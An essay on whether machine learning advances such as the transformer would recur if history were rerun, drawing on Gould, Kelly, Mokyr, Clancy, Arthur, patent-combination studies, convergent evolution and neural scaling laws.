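# Would AI Progress Repeat if History Were Rerun? Recombination, Path Dependence and Forecasting Machine Learning

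## What would it mean for AI's progress to come out the same if history were rerun?

Historians and economists have long disagreed about whether technology follows its own course or whether accident and choice shape it. One way to test the idea in imagination is to rerun history from some past date, let small accidents happen differently, and see whether the same inventions appear. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether the advances behind today's systems would appear again, and in what form. The answer affects how far anyone can steer AI. It may also affect how well anyone can forecast it, though that is a separate question.

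The thought experiment comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in *Wonderful Life* (1989) imagined rewinding the tape of life, erasing what had happened since, and letting it run again. He expected a slight change in any early event to send evolution down a path "radically different from the road actually taken". In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly applied the idea to inventions and expected them to appear in a very similar sequence every time. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, imagined a parallel universe whose history split from ours shortly after *Homo sapiens* evolved, and asked whether by 2022 its people would have wheels, steam engines, computers and social media, or machines that work on principles alien to us.

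### Path dependence and contingency

Clancy treats this as a question about path dependence. A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on which earlier events happened, and not only on underlying conditions such as the laws of physics. When path dependence is weak, different histories lead to the same outcome. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* distinguishes between processes in which early conditions keep mattering, those in which recent history matters, and those in which history makes no difference. If only recent history matters for AI, a funding decision made last year still affects its progress, but one made in the 1960s no longer does.

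In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a draft on counterfactual history, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) starts from the everyday meaning of contingency, that what happened did not have to happen. He then gives an economist's version, which depends on how many stable paths are open to a system. A system with only one returns to it after accidents, but if there are several, a small shock can decide where the system settles. For example, a marble in a bowl always ends at the bottom, but a breath of wind can determine which valley a marble on a ridge rolls into.

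### Machine translation as an example

Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of today's systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the network's outputs come close to the examples. Backpropagation makes training practical. It works backwards from the error at the output to compute how a small change in each number would alter that error, so the training program can adjust all the numbers at once to reduce it. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its compute.

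Attention lets a translation network weigh how much each word of the original sentence matters to each word it produces. Researchers first added it in 2014 to networks that read a sentence one word at a time. In 2017 a group at Google dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention to carry information between words. They named this design the transformer and first tried it on translation. Most large language models still build on it.

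Machine translation could come out "the same" at three levels of detail. A rerun of history could produce the same capability, a machine that translates French into English well enough to use. It could also produce the same family of methods, neural networks with attention. At the most detailed level, it could produce the same specific design, the 2017 transformer, down to the six layers in each half of the network.

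Kelly makes a similar distinction with the light bulb. He considers the electric incandescent bulb inevitable, but thinks the specific design, a coil of tungsten inside an oval vacuum bulb, depended on who built it and with what. Historians of Edison's lamp list 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs, who varied the filament, the wires and the base while pursuing the same general idea. Borrowing terms from biology, Kelly calls the archetype ordained and the species contingent. His earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), includes a rough estimate from the inventor Danny Hillis. Hillis supposed that tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention at once, but that fewer than one in ten of them imagines how to do it. One in ten of those works out the practical details, one in ten of those gets a design to work for long, and usually only one person gets the invention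 to catch on. These figures are an inventor's impressions rather than counts, but they illustrate Kelly's view that ideas become less inevitable as they become more specific.

Part of that pattern is plain arithmetic. Every history that contains a translating transformer also contains a translating network with attention, and every history that contains such a network also contains machine translation. The share of reruns can therefore only rise, or stay level, as the description gets coarser:

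P(specific design) ≤ P(method family) ≤ P(capability)

It is easy to call an advance inevitable if you can describe it vaguely afterwards. We need evidence to estimate how steeply the share of rerun histories that include the advance drops as the description gets more specific. Perhaps nearly every history with good machine translation gets there through attention, or perhaps half of them find some other method.

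### Arrival, order, timing and form

At each level, four things may or may not repeat. Arrival is whether the advance comes at all. Order is its place in the sequence. In our history, researchers used attention inside word-by-word networks before they built the transformer, but in another they might have gone straight to attention alone. Timing is the date, which for the transformer could have been 2010 or 2035. Form is the advance's specific design, including its layers, sizes and training tricks.

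Rerunning history also requires a threshold for when a technology has arrived. *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on Kelly's weblog The Technium, distinguishes between an invention existing at all and people adopting it widely. The picture phone existed for decades without being widely adopted. An artist sketched it in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938, and AT&T offered a commercial service in New York after the 1964 World's Fair but cancelled it after it peaked at about 500 subscribers. Whether the picture phone had "arrived" by 1970 depends on which threshold is used.

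People who use the word "inevitable" seldom claim all four. Kelly wrote in 2009 that convincing proof would require rerunning history and finding the same abstract inventions in roughly the same relative order. This standard covers arrival and order but leaves form and timing open, so a rerun that reached the transformer's equivalent in 2060 would satisfy it.

### The positions of Mechanize and Clancy

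Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Kelly. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial stake in the conclusion. They expect humanity to end up with much the same inventions whatever anyone now chooses, and to reach them "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the route, because each invention rests on earlier ones and rivals will build whatever gives a large advantage. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water's arrival. In Mokyr's terms, this is the case of one stable path. Much of their evidence comes from inventors who independently hit on the same thing and from separated societies that came to resemble each other.

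Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. He argues that policy and accident can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form. He is drawn towards Gould's view because the space of possible combinations is large, inventors search it haphazardly, and early leads reinforce themselves. He qualifies that view because the useful part of the space may be small, and people can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes.

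The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both expect major technologies to arrive, and both allow that people can affect when. Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers delay technologies and that a company can speed them up. The positions differ on the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take. On Clancy's view, machine translation researchers could have spent thirty more years on some other method before finding attention, or could have built attention networks quite differently. On the Mechanize view, both outcomes are unlikely.

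### Where the rerun starts

Clancy's parallel universe splits from ours in the Stone Age, while the Mechanize essay makes a claim about choices made from now on. Both involve rerunning history, but the questions are different, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Mokyr returns to the light bulb to show why. He thinks the question of whether the world would have had the bulb without Edison is too easy, because it takes for granted everything that Edison and his rivals already knew. He would rather ask whether other cultures would eventually have made one if the West had never discovered electricity. His answer is basically no, and he adds that without the West humanity would probably never have seen digital computers. Nobody can test this judgement, and many writers on convergence would reject it. But it is still logically possible for an invention to be close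 to certain given some body of knowledge while the knowledge itself is not certain at all.

He distinguishes three things that chance can affect: whether people acquire the relevant knowledge of nature, whether they turn that knowledge into a working technique, and whether they adopt the technique. If the rerun starts later, more of these are already settled.

- **From 1500**, all three are open. The rerun asks whether there would be computers, and so whether there would be any machine learning to compare.
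- **From 1950**, electronic computers exist and so does a mathematical model of the neuron. The rerun asks which methods researchers find, in what order, and which of them catch on.
- **From today**, the transformer, the chips, the data and the companies are all in place. The rerun asks how widely the possible continuations spread.

Only the rerun from today bears directly on forecasting, because a forecaster knows the present and has to guess what follows from it. Its answer can differ from that of a rerun from 1950. The transformer might appear in few reruns from 1950, but a forecaster in 2020 could have safely predicted that the next year's leading language models would use it. Or machine translation might arrive in every long rerun from 1950, while its state five years after any given date remained very uncertain.

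### Contingency as a share of reruns

Outcomes are seldom purely inevitable or accidental, so it helps to think of contingency as a proportion. The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) give definitions precise enough to use in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They ask which mathematical concepts isolated communities of AI agents would develop again and again, but their definitions can be applied to methods with little change.

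Their definition of developmental contingency needs only two histories. Both reach a given goal, and the concept emerges in one but not in the other. A single translation system as good as ours that contained nothing like attention would make attention developmentally contingent, however rare such systems were. Statistical contingency concerns frequencies. Fix a set of starting conditions, a goal and a deadline *T*, and let

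π = Pr(method present | goal reached by *T*, comparison conclusive)

The method is statistically contingent when 0 < π < 1. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 reruns from 1950 produce good machine translation by 2030. In 100 of those 800, nobody can decide whether the translation method counts as attention. Among the other 700, the method is attention in 630 and something else in 70, so π is 630/700, or 0.9.

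The calculation excludes the 200 reruns without good translation, so π measures how far the capability depends on the method. It does not measure how often the capability arrives, which in this example is a separate share, 0.8. The calculation also excludes the 100 undecided cases, and Hadari and Koberda want these recorded because leaving them out may bias the result. They also warn that failing to recognise a familiar concept in a strange system does not prove it is absent. An engineer from another history might describe attention as a kind of database lookup, in notation that no one here could follow at first.

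Hadari and Koberda call the condition 0 < π < 1 a minimal criterion. It is very weak, since a method that appears in 999 of 1,000 reruns meets it. For most purposes, it makes more sense to call an outcome "contingent" only if it fails to occur in a substantial share of reruns, and to estimate that share where possible.

They also separate two strengths of necessity, which correspond to arrival and timing. In the weaker version, every successful history eventually develops the concept, but the date can vary between histories (∀*h* ∃*T*). In the stronger version, every successful history develops it by the same deadline (∃*T* ∀*h*). If attention appears in every long history but at dates scattered over three centuries, a rerun that stops in 2030 will make it look contingent.

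### Inevitable and forecastable

How often an outcome would occur across reruns is a fact about possible histories, while whether anyone could have predicted it depends on what people knew at the time. Some outcomes that would occur in most reruns were predictable and others were not, and the same is true of outcomes that would occur in few, though arguments often treat the two questions together.

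| | Someone could have forecast it | No one could reasonably have forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs in most reruns** | Video calling, from 1878 | European discovery of America, from the 1400s |
| **Contingent** | The gauge of the next railway line, once neighbouring lines share one | The exact design of the first marketable light bulb |

Video calling sits in the top left because people kept predicting it and kept building it. The forecasts were right that it would arrive but wrong about when and how. Visitors to the 1964 fair expected it soon, from the telephone company, but when Kelly finally used it some 45 years later, it ran free of charge on a home computer.

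Mokyr uses the example of America, whose discovery he thinks it reasonable to call inevitable given fifteenth-century ships and navigation and European greed and curiosity. He doesn't think the date was inevitable. Yet Columbus expected to reach Asia, and no European chart gave reason to forecast a continent in between.

The Technium traces the railway gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from English tramways to English railways and then to America, as habit and existing tools carried it along. Another width would have worked, but once the surrounding lines had settled on one, an engineer could easily guess what the next line would use. By contrast, Kelly holds that the concept of the light bulb was inevitable but that nobody could have anticipated the final design.

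Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, proposed translation by computer in 1949, decades before it was achieved. No one in 1949 could have described the transformer, even if every rerun from that year would have ended up with one. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, another article from Clancy's newsletter, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional science of predicting whole societies. It grants that there is very little to say about the long-run outlook for technology and even less about its exact form. This is consistent with Clancy's view that the major paradigms would keep turning up in reruns. Even if a method would have been discovered anyway, a forecaster can predict it only with some knowledge of the regularity it will exploit, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can have that knowledge before the discovery itself.

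## How are new technologies built from old ones, and how far does that fix their order?

Barnett and colleagues expect a fixed route partly because each invention builds on earlier ones. Economists use the term "recombination" for combining existing technologies into a new one. Joseph Schumpeter described invention this way in 1911, and a group of American writers developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s, in reaction to the view that new devices come from the genius of great men. If technology grows this way, some orders of invention are impossible. The fewer orders that remain possible, the more this supports the case for a fixed route.

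### Components that become components

The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, which covers a speech recognition algorithm as well as a diesel engine. All but the simplest technologies consist of parts, and each part has its own job, so it is a technology too. A jet engine has an air intake, a compressor, a combustion system, a turbine and an exhaust. The compressor in turn has systems for setting the angle of its vanes and controlling pressure surges. Arthur finds that such hierarchies can run five or six layers deep. They also extend upwards, since a jet engine is itself part of an aircraft.

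Every technology also exploits some regularity, a stable pattern in nature, logic or behaviour. A clock exploits the fact that certain objects, such as a pendulum or a quartz crystal, oscillate at a fixed frequency. Arthur distinguishes this fact from the idea of using it, which for a clock is to count the oscillations. He calls a technology an "invention" only if it achieves its purpose through a new idea of this kind. By that standard, James Watt's separate condenser improved the steam engine but was not an invention, because it did not change the engine's basic principle.

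Most of the work of invention is solving problems that the first idea creates. Gary Starkweather saw early on that a laser could paint an image onto the drum of a copier, and others had the same idea. But the laser was too heavy to swing back and forth thousands of times a second, so he kept it still and moved the beam with a spinning, many-sided mirror. Machining the mirror's sides to line up within the required six arc-seconds would have cost too much, so he designed a lens that corrected the error. Arthur calls this process recursive. It continues level by level until every remaining problem has a solution that already exists or can be built from existing pieces.

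No one could have made a laser printer before the laser, so recombination limits the order of inventions. But Arthur denies that it predetermines the sequence. The sequence also depends on when people discover new phenomena, which needs arise, and who responds to them. John Tyndall noticed in 1876 that a *Penicillium* mould held back bacteria, and André Gratia noticed it again in the 1920s. Alexander Fleming saw it in 1928 and was the first to pursue it as a treatment. Usable penicillin took another 13 years, because a team at Oxford still had to isolate the substance, purify it and find a way to produce it.

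### Two centuries of patent codes

Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, tried to measure recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new about an invention with one or more technology codes from a list of about 161,000. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing. The researchers treated each code as a building block and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

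Of all the patents in the period, 77 per cent have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 per cent. Throughout the two centuries, about 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and about 40 per cent reused an old one. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew in step with the numbers of patents and combinations. Its growth then slowed sharply, while patents and combinations kept growing. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors have since worked almost entirely by combining technologies that already existed.

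Part of the slowdown may come from how the Patent Office maintains its list of codes. When examiners add a code, they apply it to every earlier patent that fits, so a building block that nobody had identified in 1880 can appear in the data as if it had been available then. The codes also cover only what is new in an invention. A patent with a single code may describe a machine full of older parts, so the 77 per cent is not an estimate of how much invention relies on existing technology. The researchers also did not try to measure which patents mattered.

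### Whole technologies as parts

Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, asked whether inventors do better to build from finished technologies or from basic components. In their model, a technology is a set of components, and an inventor holds a random selection of the existing components. Fink and Teimouri combine several components into a single new one, then calculate whether this lets an inventor with the same number of components make more technologies on average.

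They illustrate this with the letters a, b, c and d, which spell ten English words if letters may repeat. An inventor who picks one letter at random can expect to spell 0.25 words, because only "a" is a word by itself. Adding "ad" as a fifth piece raises the expected number to (1 + 3)/5, or 0.8, because picking "a" still gives one word and picking "ad" gives three words that use only those two letters. With two picks, the extra piece raises the expected number from about 1.3 to 2.1, but with three it lowers it from 4.25 to 4, because it takes the place of letters the inventor needs.

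Fink and Teimouri use the term "expanding module" for a combination that raises the total. They looked for such modules in English words, recipes and treatments that combine several drugs. The table counts combinations of up to five components that appear in at least one word, recipe or treatment.

| | Technologies | Basic components | Combinations | Expanding modules | Share of modules that are complete technologies |
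|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 38,970 | 26 letters | 128,413 | 4,426 | 98.70% |
| Recipes | 56,498 | 381 ingredients | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 96.88% |
| Drug therapies | 1,363 | 901 drugs | 3,130 | 1,381 | 98.62% |

Almost every useful module was a complete technology rather than a fragment of one. When the researchers combined the best available pair twenty times in a row, the number of technologies an inventor could make rose by a factor of 2 to 28, depending on the domain. They take these results as confirmation that people build technologies from earlier ones, not from scratch.

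However, the test is somewhat biased towards that result. Once a two-drug therapy counts as a single component, anyone who picks it already has a working therapy, whereas one of its drugs helps only someone who also picks the other. In the drug data, 98.62 per cent of 1,381 is 1,362, so nearly all of the 1,363 known therapies passed the test, which shows little more than that a finished therapy is useful to have. The calculation also ignores dates. It gives a reason why recombination would be an efficient way to search, but the evidence that inventors worked this way still comes mostly from histories like Arthur's.

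### What a prerequisite graph rules out

A prerequisite graph shows which technologies must exist before which others. Each technology is a dot, with arrows pointing from it to the technologies that require it. Players of strategy games call this a tech tree, though it is not strictly a tree, because branches join when an invention has more than one prerequisite.

Suppose there are six inventions. A, B and C need no earlier invention, D needs A and B, E needs B and C, and F needs D and E. Without these requirements, there would be 6! = 720 possible orders. With them, F must come last, because D and E together require all the others, and either D or E must come fifth. If E is fifth, the first four are A, B, C and D, with D after both A and B. A third of the 24 arrangements of those four meet that condition, which gives 8 orders. By symmetry, there are another 8 with D fifth. The requirements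 therefore allow 16 of the 720 orders, or about 2 per cent.

A graph of only six inventions rules out all but 16 of the 720 possible orders, which is the best argument that recombination fixes the order of invention. Yet D comes before E in half of those 16, so someone who knew the whole graph in advance still couldn't tell which of the two to expect first.

The graph is also stricter than most real cases, because it treats every ingredient as indispensable. Technologies often have substitute routes, which are different sets of prerequisites that lead to the same capability. A clock needs something that oscillates steadily, which can be a pendulum or a crystal. The engineers who built the first atomic bombs had to separate two kinds of uranium, and Arthur lists four proposed methods, each based on a different physical principle: centrifuges, electromagnets, diffusion through a porous barrier,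 and diffusion driven by heat.

Suppose F in the example needs D *or* E, instead of both. This substitute route raises the number of allowed orders from 16 to 36. F comes last in 16 of them, fifth in 16 and fourth in 4, so in 20 of the 36 orders people reach F while D or E is still missing.

These counts are not probabilities, because some of the allowed orders may be far more likely than others. They also apply only if all six inventions eventually arrive. If nobody takes an interest in C, E is never invented, and under the stricter rule neither is F. The arrows also don't show when an invention will arrive. Glassblowing began in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago, and the earliest evidence of an hourglass, which requires blown glass, is an Italian painting from 1338. Glassblowing had therefore existed for some 1,300 years before anyone is known to have used it to make an hourglass, and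 by then Europe already had mechanical clocks.

### How hindsight shapes a tech tree

The hourglass example comes from Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who describes in Asterisk how he built a graph of the whole history of technology by hand, mostly from Wikipedia. It contains more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 connections. He included a technology if it offered a new capability and, as a rule of thumb, had its own Wikipedia page. He dated each one to its first practical version, which is often a matter of judgement. He could have dated the light-emitting diode to 1927, when a Soviet scientist made the first working one, 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or 1968, when Hewlett-Packard used it in displays.

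Many of his arrows show influence rather than necessity. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen to build a camera with a revolving mechanism to photograph Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably influenced the movie camera that Edison's laboratory produced in 1891. This is good history, but it doesn't imply that a world without revolvers would have had no cinema. Reading the arrows as prerequisites makes the order of inventions look more fixed than it was.

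The choice of what to include has a similar effect. People write Wikipedia pages about inventions that worked and mattered, so the graph has few dead ends and no technologies that people could have built but never did. It normally shows only the first of several independent inventions, which removes repeats that we might use to judge whether an invention would recur. He makes an exception when the separate versions had different consequences, as with the three or four inventions of writing. The graph is also incomplete, as he admits. With 1,700 connections for 1,550 technologies, the average technology has about 1.1 arrows leading to it, while a technology that combines two earlier ones should have at least two.

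Fortier-Dubois does not think anyone can use his graph to predict the next big technology. Players of games such as *Civilization*, which popularised tech trees, can see the branches they haven't reached yet, but real inventors can see only what has already been built.

### The parts of the transformer

The transformer is recent enough that its parts are well documented. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which kept the general layout of earlier translation networks, with one half reading a sentence and the other half writing the translation. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, traces the parts through earlier papers and calls the result "a modest conceptual leap". The table's last column gives a judgement of whether the transformer strictly needed each part.

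| Part | What it does | Where it came from | Strictly necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighs how much each word matters to each other word | Translation networks in 2014, then within a single text in 2016 | Yes, by definition |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input back to its output | Image recognition | No, but training is much harder without them |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | A 2016 paper on neural networks | No |
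| Backpropagation | Computes how to adjust the network's numbers | Known since the 1980s | Perhaps not in principle, but no substitute has matched it at scale |
| Parallel hardware | Does many calculations at once | Graphics chips, which proved themselves on large image networks in 2012 | Not to work, but to be worth building |

Residual connections give the error signal a direct path back through the network, so it does not fade across many layers. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) reviews evidence that image transformers fail to train at all without the connection around attention, while removing the one around the other half of each layer does only modest damage. The evidence on language models is less settled. In the first experiments of *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026), small models that lacked either connection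 did as badly as models that lacked both, though the paper calls this result only "apparently clean".

Researchers have used a modified form of attention to train transformers that have neither residual connections nor normalisation, though training took about five times as many steps. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) cites another team that trained image transformers stably without residual connections by carefully choosing the network's starting values. That team concluded that the connections are not fundamental.

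So researchers could in principle have developed the transformer even if no one had invented residual connections. But the people who found these workarounds already knew that transformers were worth the effort. Researchers who stacked attention layers in 2017 without residual connections would probably have seen training fail, and might reasonably have blamed attention.

Normalisation is easier to replace. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) puts a simple function in its place:

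DyT(*x*) = γ · tanh(α*x*) + β

Here α, β and γ are numbers that the network learns. The tanh function squeezes very large values into a fixed range, and it works on each value separately, whereas normalisation computes averages over many values. Other researchers used further training to remove normalisation from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, and its prediction error rose by only about 0.03. This second result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had originally trained the model with normalisation.

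Evolution strategies are a possible substitute for backpropagation. They make many randomly altered copies of a network, score them all, and shift the network towards the alterations that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports a small language model trained this way from scratch. Its best result was 3.40 bits per byte of text, the average information it needed to identify the next byte, where blind guessing would need 8. Training with two copies per step did much worse than training with larger populations. The model was a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. The experiment shows that some language models can learn without backpropagation, but not that anyone could have trained a competitive transformer without it.

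Parallel hardware was necessary in a different sense. One slow processor could eventually compute the same translation. But Vaswani and colleagues had a practical reason to drop recurrence, because a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, while attention can process all the words of a training sentence at once. Their design reached record translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics chips. Without parallel chips, they would have had much less reason to try it.

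Attention is arguably the only strict prerequisite among the five parts, since the others either had substitutes or only made the design practical. A graph that showed all five as indispensable would rule out histories that were possible. All five were available by 2016, yet Gundersen finds that in early 2017 attention was not widely seen as the next logical step. Whether researchers could have missed it altogether depends on how good the rival designs were.

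### The size of the space

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 subsets of two or more. Ten components give 45 pairs and 1,013 subsets, while a hundred give 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. The 161,000 codes in the patent system give about 13 billion pairs alone. Some economists have built models of economic growth on this rapid increase in combinations.

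A space this large favours path dependence, because people can only try a tiny part of it and what they try next depends on what they already have. Fink and Teimouri point out that a finished technology brings everything that uses it a step closer, so inventors with limited resources tend towards whatever is nearby. Two histories that complete different technologies first will then have different things nearby, and may diverge further. The patent record shows this kind of local search, since in about half of recent patents with several technology codes, all the codes come from the same broad class. Fink and Teimouri also think long-term technology forecasts have a poor record partly because the technologies of two years from now will use those of next year, which don't exist yet.

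Clancy's reply that the useful part of the space may be small is somewhat persuasive. The 901 drugs in Fink and Teimouri's data can form 405,450 pairs, but there are only 1,363 known therapies using any number of them. However, doctors know only about the combinations that someone has tried. Youn and colleagues found that inventors have patented far fewer combinations than are possible. They suggest that inventors may be stuck on established paths, or that the missing combinations may be useless, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

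There is hardly any sign that the oldest codes are the most heavily used, which counts against a simple form of path dependence in which technologies gain an advantage merely by being early. But a code usually covers a general function, so the finding doesn't exclude lock-in, where an early lead makes one specific design hard to abandon.

Histories can differ even when few combinations are useful. Suppose 1,000 components form 499,500 possible pairs, of which 100 are useful, and inventors have time to try 5,000 pairs, or about 1 per cent. If they choose at random, they find about one useful pair in each history, and the chance that inventors in a second history find the same one is about 1 in 100. Now suppose inventors can rule out 98 per cent of the pairs without building them, and never rule out a useful one. About 10,000 pairs remain, so they can try half. They then find about 50 useful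 pairs in each history, and inventors in a second history have an even chance of finding each of those.

The useful part is the same size in both cases, but in the second the inventors know roughly where to look. Real inventors must have some of this knowledge, since they return to certain combinations far more often than they would in a random search. They may partly understand what generally makes combinations work, and partly just copy whatever succeeded last time.

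## Why might different routes lead to the same machine learning methods?

Inventors in separate histories may find the same methods because they can use the same facts of nature. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur gives the example of oil refining, which works because the components of vaporised crude oil condense at different temperatures. That is true in every history, so oil refineries could be invented in any of them.

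The argument from regularities starts from Arthur's point that every technology exploits some stable pattern. The pattern doesn't depend on who finds it or when. Few possible combinations of components exploit a pattern well enough to be useful, and inventors can reach those few by many routes. Histories that start differently should therefore end up with much the same technologies.

Hardly anyone disputes that the patterns exist independently of their discoverers, but people disagree about how few designs work and how many routes lead to them. Suppose five routes lead to some method, and researchers in any one history have a 30 per cent chance of completing each route, independently of the others. The probability that they complete none is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the method appears in about 83 per cent of histories. Having many routes helps much less if they all depend on the same earlier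 invention. If only half of histories have that invention, the method appears in about 42 per cent of all histories.

### Convergent evolution

Biologists have argued about a similar claim for decades. Convergent evolution is the independent origin of similar forms or functions in separate lineages. The palaeontologist Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, cites it against Gould and argues that life's narrow range of workable designs "leaves evolution with surprisingly few choices". He notes that flight evolved at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs, and possibly four times. He even considers something very like a human inevitable. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* recalls his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. Barnett and colleagues use a similar image, a stream,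 for civilisation.

The standard example of convergent evolution is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive layer. Vertebrates have one, and so do squid and octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours before either lineage had complex eyes. Conway Morris adds the warnowiids, single-celled organisms with a camera-like eye of their own. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, explain why this structure might recur. Light is nearly everywhere, the laws of optics are the same everywhere, and many different proteins can make a transparent lens. There are few good designs for an image-forming eye, and evolution can reach them from many starting points.

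Kelly extends this reasoning to technology, taking repeated inventions as a sign that it converges as life does. But Powell and Mariscal warn against counting repetitions without asking what caused them. *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of specialised forms, but they began with nearly the same developmental machinery. The repetition may only reflect what that machinery produces easily, so it is weak evidence about a rerun that begins before lizards existed. Flowers have evolved specialised shapes for beetle pollination more than 20 times, but this could happen only in a world with beetles. Powell and Mariscal give more weight to a few convergences between distant lineages than to dozens between close relatives.

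Even the camera eye may not have evolved entirely independently in vertebrates and squid. All known animal eyes depend on certain inherited genes during development, including one called *Pax-6*, so one could suspect that both groups inherited the eye. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* starts the development of an eye but does not cause the arrangement of lens and retina that makes the two eyes alike. The light-sensitive cell is a harder problem because it may have originated only once. Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes would probably recur if the rerun began with such cells, but that nobody knows whether the cells themselves would recur. Mokyr's answer about the light bulb had the same structure.

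Gould accepted that natural laws restrict the general forms of organisms, but thought the restrictions too loose to fix the details. An experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* shows how much the answer to whether evolution repeats itself depends on the level of detail. Richard Lenski and colleagues grew 12 initially identical populations, and after more than 30,000 generations one evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Lenski's team presented this as evidence of historical contingency. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations happened by chance, but calls the contingency "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can already use citrate and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability from plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. So a given population may well never acquire the ability, even though bacteria in general have acquired it repeatedly.

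### How invention differs from evolution

Inventors have some advantages over evolution that should make convergence more likely. Clancy points out that they can survey the possibilities much better. An animal lineage can only modify what it already has, so a squid cannot borrow a lens from a fish, and every intermediate form has to survive. Engineers can abandon a design, start again, and copy a part from an unrelated field. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections borrowed from image recognition. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) considers neither recombination nor the capture of newly discovered phenomena to be Darwinian.

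However, borrowing also makes repeated inventions weaker evidence that different routes lead to the same methods. The ancestors of squid and humans evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years, but machine learning researchers can read each other's papers within days. If ten laboratories adopt the same method, nine may have copied it. Deliberate search also depends on what people want and how they measure success. Light was the same for every animal that evolved eyes, whereas researchers chose the tests that a translation method has to do well on.

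The length of the rerun also matters. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* points out that over a short period, lineages may converge on a nearby optimum without reaching the best one they could find over a longer period. Neural networks have dominated machine learning only since about 2012, so a design that everyone uses today could be the best that exists or just the best that was easy to reach from earlier designs.

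### Scaling laws across architectures

Machine learning relies on regularities in data more than on regularities in physics. A network can translate a sentence it has never seen only because languages have patterns, and it would learn nothing useful from random noise. These patterns may also determine which methods work.

Scaling laws are one candidate. In a simple form, the error *L* of a network with *N* adjustable numbers is

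*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + *aN*^(−α)

where *L*∞ is the error that no network could remove, *a* sets the height of the curve and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. This is called a power law. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), found power laws relating error to the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better network designs lowered the curve, but didn't appear to change its exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for the size of transformer language models, and the ratio of a network's depth to its width made little difference.

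In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed an explanation for why such different networks follow curves of the same form. Photographs of a face contain millions of pixels, but the face varies in only a few ways, such as its angle, lighting and expression. Sharma and Kaplan assumed that the examples in a dataset that varies in *d* ways lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, and that a network with *N* adjustable numbers can divide this surface into about *N* regions.

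1. Each region is about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide.
2. If the network fits a flat piece to a smooth curve within each region, its miss is proportional to the square of the width, or *N*^(−2/*d*).
3. If training measures error as the square of the miss, the error is proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*), so α is about 4/*d*.

Data that vary in 8 ways would give an exponent of 0.5, and an exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 ways. The calculation doesn't include attention or any other part of the network's design.

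Eric Michaud and colleagues reach a similar result by another route in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, some useful far more often than others, and that the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+α)). A network with room for *n* skills learns the *n* most common ones, and its remaining error comes from the rest. Their frequencies add up to a total proportional to *n*^(−α), which is again a power law whose exponent comes from the data.

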